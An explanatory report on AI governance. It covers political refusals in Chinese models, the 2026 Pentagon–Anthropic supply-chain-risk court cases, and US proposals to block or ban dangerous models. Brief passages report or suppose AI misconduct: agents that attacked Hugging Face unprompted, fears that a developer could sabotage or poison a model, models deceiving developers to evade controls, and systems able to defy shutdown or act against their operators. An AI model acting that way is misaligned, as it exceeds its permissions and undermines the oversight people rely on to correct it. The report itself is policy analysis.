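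Counting refusals can understate the problem because models can evade a request without refusing it. In Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from 62 points to about 20, but evasions, such as directing the user to official channels, were more common. These made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English.

The evidence is mixed. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that many models, including Baidu's popular Wenxiaoyan, were not clearly more likely to refuse to discuss political figures from their own country. Some apparent refusals came from models that did not know the person. Liu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of other harmful requests and found no statistically reliable difference between Chinese and American models.

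These studies cannot separate the effects of the law and the training data. But the official standard requires companies to make their models refuse certain political questions, and the CAC has said publicly that it got companies to improve their political filters. Regulation is therefore very likely a major cause of the gap, although nobody has measured how much of it regulation explains.

### Effects outside China

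The political restrictions also affect people outside China. Every copy of a model downloaded abroad includes any refusals that developers have trained into its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the behaviour came from the weights and how much from filters that a company adds to its own service.

Foreign models also pick up some of the slant. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports such a difference for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. These models learn partly from state-controlled media. A government can thus influence a foreign model without legal power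 over its developer, although it can't make the developer test for dangerous capabilities this way.

### The "censor's toolkit"

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods work equally well for whoever chooses the values. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

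Ball and Hackemann describe three points at which a developer can intervene. Filtering the training data is expensive but has the deepest effect, because the model never learns the missing facts. Training the model afterwards on preferred answers or written principles costs less and has a lasting effect, though people can sometimes undo it. Hidden instructions and output filters are cheap and quick to change, but superficial. As an example of output filtering, they cite journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of President Xi Jinping with a refusal.

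According to reports from 2024, the CAC wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. These figures are far higher than the minimums in the 2025 standard, so companies may have faced heavier demands than those in the published rules.

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments can censor in other ways, such as by banning a model outright, which China also does. But a ban deprives a country of a useful product, whereas alignment lets the state keep the product and remove political content. Better alignment therefore reduces what a state gives up by censoring.

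Ball and Hackemann partly accept the objection that courts and constitutions protect citizens in democracies. They think the US Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models. But this protection depends on a strong rule of law and on a state's practical ability to check what a model does. The Constitution may also protect a company owner who slants a model. They cite Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, whose tone soon changed. They want alignment research to continue, because unaligned systems are dangerous too, and they call for independent audits, tests for censorship and competition between models.

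Political slant also appears without any state order. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 politically relevant people and found significant differences over progressive values even among American models.

### What China's rules imply for democracies

Some critics fear that a US licensing system for AI would become a tool of political control, as in China. The Chinese rules show that this is technically easy. Once developers need approval before release and regulators have a list of forbidden outputs, adding a political item to the list requires no new institution. The standard's broad wording makes this even easier. Its first group of risks ends with any "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so officials can extend the group by changing a different rule.

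But China's government already censored newspapers and social media before it wrote safety rules for AI, so it was always likely to censor chatbots too. Pan and Xu describe the AI rules as an extension of an older system in which the state makes internet companies remove forbidden content and punishes those that fail. China's example therefore doesn't show how likely a democracy with independent courts is to misuse a licensing law.

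A democracy could reduce the risk by limiting pre-release tests to specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and not testing a model's opinions. That would make it harder to disguise political censorship as a safety measure. Officials could still delay a model made by a critic of the government, so the law would also need deadlines, written reasons for decisions, and a right to appeal in court. US drug law provides the last two.

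## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how much protection an AI developer in conflict with the government gets from written reasons and a right of appeal. In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that excludes a supplier's products from government systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Congress had passed the two statutes behind the designation years before the military used large language models. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

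### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes the relationship in detail, based mostly on facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

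The military version of Claude came with fewer restrictions than the public one. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the contract had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

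In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand a general policy by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

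Anthropic gave a different reason for each refusal. It argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. Better models might resolve the concern about weapons, but they would make the one about surveillance worse.

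The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should set the limits than about any planned use.

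Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, and to cut it off from the department, its partners and the rest of the government. Alternatively, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

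These threats rest on opposite views of the company. A government that suspected a supplier of sabotage would be unlikely to force it to provide software for military systems. The threat of compulsion makes more sense if the department wanted Claude and objected only to Anthropic's conditions on its use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

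### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted on social media that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

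Officials prepared the legal case afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risks the company posed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the department's decision in two letters that same day.

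The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and applied the ban to defence contracts. Lin dates this order to 5 March, but the appeals court that heard the other case dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Without waiting for a legal finding, some other agencies cut off Claude within hours of the president's post, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it the next day. An early account by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, found that the government had issued no general instructions to carry out the president's order, so agencies that had nothing to do with weapons or intelligence were acting on a social media post.

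Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. This was the company's own forecast and assumed that the whole ban would take effect, which it never fully did. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban.

### The two statutes

The Pentagon based the designation on two similarly worded laws whose differences mattered in court. Both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

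| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence bill of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Purpose or effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
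| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Legal challenge | Ordinary federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Congress wrote the first law because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left the military open to attack through the equipment it bought. Lin quotes the department's 2012 instructions, which described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The law covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. It gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases, or over what defence contractors buy for unrelated work.

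The second law lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier of information technology from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. Anthropic said Congress had meant the law to target "[h]ostile nation states and other bad actors", but the government read it more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under this law, so Anthropic had to go to court there as well as in California.

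### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the administration complied and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim.

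Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that the Constitution protects what they said, that the government's response was harsh enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Even then, the government can win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

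The third part is the hardest to judge in this case. Amodei's statement of 26 February rejected a contract term and publicly criticised the government, so the ban the next day could have been a response to either. Lin thought the timing pointed to retaliation, but the officials' words are better evidence. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had begun behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

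The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It also argued that officials who objected to the company's speech would not have gone on negotiating with it. But Lin thought the negotiations showed that the department had wanted a deal all along, and had punished Anthropic publicly while privately working towards one. She also pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and recorded no supply chain concerns.

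Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. The lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair procedure. The company had no chance to respond before the ban, so it could not correct a basic mistake. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But a model does not change once it is on the department's systems, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. An update means installing a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government did not contest this evidence.

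Lin held that the designation did not meet the terms of § 3252. She read that law as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. The department had also broken its own rules, which required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who ran a different office and was negotiating against the company, assessed it instead. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the discussion of less intrusive measures that the law requires. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

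Anthropic lost on one point because Lin found it had not shown that the president lacked authority to order every agency to stop using its products.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" and "deny"

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under § 4713 while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. With Lin's injunction also in force, contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could for other government work (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

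The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The judges disagreed about whether a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, reports that the majority read Section 4713 as applying regardless of motive. What counted, the majority wrote, was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The section applies when someone may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product so as to "deny" its function or use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", and neither definition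 refers to motive. Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training it, and some of that training makes Claude decline requests, so its conduct can fit both definitions.

Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's history in Congress, and reached the opposite answer. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is certain to be manipulating its product if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

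The wording offers some support for both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items do not require malice. It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and readers usually take a general phrase in that position to mean more of the same kind of thing. For example, a warning that someone might "steal, forge or otherwise tamper with" a document does not refer to the secretary who files it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

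Henderson's reading fits the list better. The majority's reading is possible, but it treats an ordinary feature of AI products as a security risk. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. Under the majority's definitions, all of them "manipulate" their products to "deny" certain uses. An agency head who wanted to exclude one of these developers would still have to find that this was necessary for national security, but the majority said that judges owe the department more deference on such questions.

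### The two judgments compared

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because officials had no specific reason to expect sabotage | Yes, because it restricts what Claude will do |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
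| Was the procedure fair? | No, because Anthropic had no warning | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could then contest the decision |
| Result | Designation and ban unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The two courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures under different laws. Lin considered a statute about adversaries and the two social media posts, which went far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain. It is easier to defend that exclusion as a response to a contract dispute than to explain why the housing finance agency should stop using Claude.

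But the judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. Katsas wrote that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. Lin described one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. He said the dispute had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software supplier. Nobody at the company tried to stop it, and Amodei assured the department before the ban that he had no objection.

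They also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own ruling of 18 August about Hesai, which the government had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that the government must warn a company and hear its reply before labelling it a security risk, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Section 4713 lets an agency head delay notice for urgent reasons, but the urgency is hard to see here, since Hegseth was prepared to leave Claude on military systems for up to six months.

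Party loyalty explains only some of the split. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since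 2018.

The government also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about the constitutional questions, the Supreme Court may have to settle them.

### Can an army depend on a supplier with conditions?

The government's best argument is that an army plans its operations around its equipment and must not find out during an attack that a supplier objects. This argument holds even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps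 control over lawful military uses of its product.

Michael gave the court an example of this uncertainty. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. The company was offering flexibility, but a commander under fire would not want to depend on a phone call to the company. There is also a question of who should decide, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no such power over a chief executive. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

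If the department disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought from someone else. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. Lin's orders left the department free to stop using Claude. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on a Yale law journal's blog, notes that the department did not simply wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The department also tried to stop other customers from dealing with Anthropic.

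The fear of a sudden cut-off also had little factual support. On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk of future updates. By August the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version of the model. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so its argument rested only on its distrust of the company.

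These replies do not refute two parts of the government's argument. The first is that a model's trained refusals are less predictable than a contract clause. A clause forbids a known category of use, whereas a model trained on general principles might decline an order that nobody thought to test. The department tests each version before using it, and the government did not show that these tests were inadequate, but no set of tests can cover every situation.

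The other is about subcontractors. Even if the department stops buying Claude, it may still depend on it through a company that has built Claude into a targeting or logistics product. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with this. Lin answered that Michael had never mentioned the problem in his memo, and that contractors generally may not give subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has barred. But that rule exempts standard commercial products, and Claude might count as one. The department could have closed the gap by forbidding Claude in its contracts for sensitive systems. Such a ban would have been much narrower than Hegseth's and quite close to the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

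The government's later behaviour also suggests it did not expect sabotage. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Officials who believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would not have let an intelligence agency use it.

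### What the law allowed and the courts prevented

As in the Fable dispute, officials did not need an AI law to act against an AI developer. The department used two procurement statutes, the president used his authority over federal agencies, and Hegseth had threatened to use a third statute, which dates from the Korean War. Opponents of new AI laws sometimes cite such disputes as a warning about what officials would do with more power. A narrower definition of "supply chain risk" in the 2018 act would have protected Anthropic better than the lack of an AI law did.

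The requirement to give written reasons proved useful. Lin could compare Michael's memo with the emails he was sending the same week, and the government had to defend the memo's claims about the technology, which exposed its mistakes. Her court also acted fast, blocking the ban 17 days after Anthropic sued. The broadest measure, the order that contractors cut all ties with the company, failed once the government had to name a law that authorised it.

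Judges gave much less protection against the narrower exclusion. It has remained in force since March, and the department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude fell in early September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Congress provided no check. Its committees received letters that lacked the legally required discussion, and they did not ask for more.

Even an unsuccessful ban can influence other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. These groups all supported Anthropic, and nobody has measured how much companies have changed what they say. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits at once, and former judges, retired officers and employees of its competitors filed briefs supporting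 it in Washington. But a start-up that depended on one Pentagon contract would probably have signed before the deadline.

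## US bills to block or ban dangerous models

In both of Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026, officials relied on laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Several proposals would give the government explicit power to stop a dangerous AI model. They differ mainly in what officials must prove and who else must agree.

None of the proposals is law. Legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

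### Amodei's proposals of June and November 2026

Until this year, Anthropic mostly asked lawmakers for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so strict rules might have burdened companies while missing the real risks. He and other safety advocates preferred measures that "preserve optionality", such as disclosure laws, which help a government react quickly later. A stronger version, radical optionality, is that governments should invest heavily now in expertise, information and legal powers, but wait to impose strict rules until the dangers are clearer.

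By June, Amodei thought they were clear enough. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. A qualified outside body would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

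Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published with the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's Act, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish its own review.

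Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of options for blocking models. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- the company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with safeguards in place.

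The agency could then seek fines or forbid the company to release further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic says Congress could make the agency sue for these remedies, with temporary orders allowed in an emergency. Congress could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, and require equal treatment of models with equal capabilities and a fast appeal to the courts. OpenAI had published a weaker proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a release.

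Over the summer, Amodei became convinced that controls on release would come too late. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors do at banks.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for a law. The law would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and believes that companies can build it safely.

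A power to block training would close the gap that the EU's AI Act leaves for research and internal use. But it would be harder for a court to supervise. A decision to block training depends on forecasts about a model that does not yet exist, so a judge could not order tests as they could for a finished model.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Between Amodei's two essays on pacing, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

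Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make this case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

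Suppose, for example, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of enabling a $50 billion cyberattack within a month, and that blocking it for the month would cost its users and developer $2 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so blocking the model is worth the cost. Under the draft, the judge must weigh the $2 billion but has no instruction to weigh the $5 billion. A 10 per cent chance might also not count as an imminent risk, in which case the judge could not block the model.

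The draft is also lenient on evaluators. They could certify themselves and accept fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee didn't depend on their findings. If they discovered an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set standards for evaluators. But Hashim prefers Anthropic's draft on a few points, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

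Anthropic also proposed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Its draft would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but keep child-safety and civil-rights laws. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and the October draft fell well short of that standard.

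Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he explained that the draft put the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a "floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

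Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's wish to protect itself from a capricious government. One clause, which supports this reading, would bar every agency and official except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and would require the department to go to court first. In June, the department had used its export-control powers to issue a cease-and-desist directive about Fable (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026) without first going to court.

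### The Sanders–Casar ban

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions. One covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

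The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level regulator, advised by experts, had rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to defy a shutdown command. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

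The first definition is broader than the bill's title suggests. Matching people across many tasks is a much lower standard than exceeding them at nearly everything, the usual meaning of superintelligence. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing humans "in domain after domain". The ban might already apply to the best models on sale, depending on how officials counted tasks.

A ban protects against the dangers of training better than any of Anthropic's proposals, provided that laboratories obey it and foreign ones stop too. Foreign laboratories would continue unless other governments joined, so the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements. Amodei's plan has less of this problem because it slows companies without stopping them. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and has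 other ways to slow China down.

Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly proposed milder measures. In Britain, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced a bill in 2025 to create an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators and accredit outside auditors.

### Patel's argument against a power to block models

Dwarkesh Patel argued against this kind of law in March, before any of these texts appeared. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), he accepts that the Pentagon had good reasons to stop buying from a supplier that set conditions, but is alarmed that it also tried to destroy the supplier's business.

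Patel expects AI systems to do nearly all the work of soldiers, police and officials within 20 years, so a government with obedient AI would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse. As examples, he cites the East German border guards who would not fire on the crowds at the Berlin Wall in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on.

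AI also makes surveillance cheap. Patel assumes 100 million security cameras in the United States, one image from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per image and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. On those assumptions, monitoring one camera costs about $315 a year, and monitoring all of them costs a little over $30 billion. If prices fall tenfold each year, as he expects, the total would fall to about $300 million two years later. He says much of this surveillance may already be legal, because Americans have little constitutional protection for data they share with companies.

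AI is therefore what a would-be despot would most want to control, and Patel thinks safety law would provide the means. Its central terms, such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk", are so vague that officials could apply them to almost anything. He gives three examples:

- A model tells users that the government's tariffs are misguided. Officials call it deceptive or manipulative and forbid its release.
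- A model refuses to help with mass surveillance. Officials call it a threat to national security.
- A model refuses an order because of its own sense of right and wrong. Officials call it an autonomy risk, since it acts independently of the government.

His evidence is that the Pentagon used older laws to threaten Anthropic. If officials could stretch those laws, he asks, why give them powers designed for AI?

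Patel sees a strong argument for regulation. Safety work takes money and time, so a careful company may fall behind a careless one unless every company has to do it. He concedes that coordination could reduce some of the risk and that some regulation is probably inevitable. But he says he does not know how to design a regulator without giving a government a "huge tempting opportunity" to seize control.

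Patel would prefer to regulate specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be illegal if a person did them without AI. He would also restrict what the government itself may do with AI. His model is the Industrial Revolution, which produced chemical weapons and aerial bombing. Free countries restricted those weapons without giving the state control of all industry. His approach depends on many companies being able to build advanced AI, which he expects. If only one organisation could build robot armies and nobody could close its lead, he agrees that it should not be a private company.

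Laws on harmful uses have a serious weakness because they rely on punishment. Punishment can deter a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, but nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no criminal user to deter. Congress could hold the developer liable, but fines and damages would come too late if an engineered virus had already spread. Patel also expects many developers to match today's best models within about a year. That would give dangerous capabilities to people the law does not deter. It would also limit what the government could achieve by blocking a model, since many others like it would soon exist.

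### Can a law be narrow enough?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said it was hypocritical for people who wanted government control of AI to side with Anthropic against the Pentagon. Rob Wiblin, the host of another podcast, replied in March that the terms and purpose of a government's involvement matter as well as its extent (Wiblin, 2026). Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people pass.

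This fully answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it is a weaker answer to Patel, who worries that nobody can choose the fire chief in advance. A law on AI will outlast the officials Congress wrote it for, so Congress should assume that some later official will take bribes. Wiblin reasons the same way when he says that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

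Amodei answers that the blocking power should cover only the four named risks and that the law should include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The definitions in Anthropic's framework also exclude some of Patel's examples. Deception counts as a safety incident only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An unwelcome opinion about trade does not meet that definition. "National security" is not one of the four risks, so a refusal to help with surveillance would not be grounds for blocking a model.

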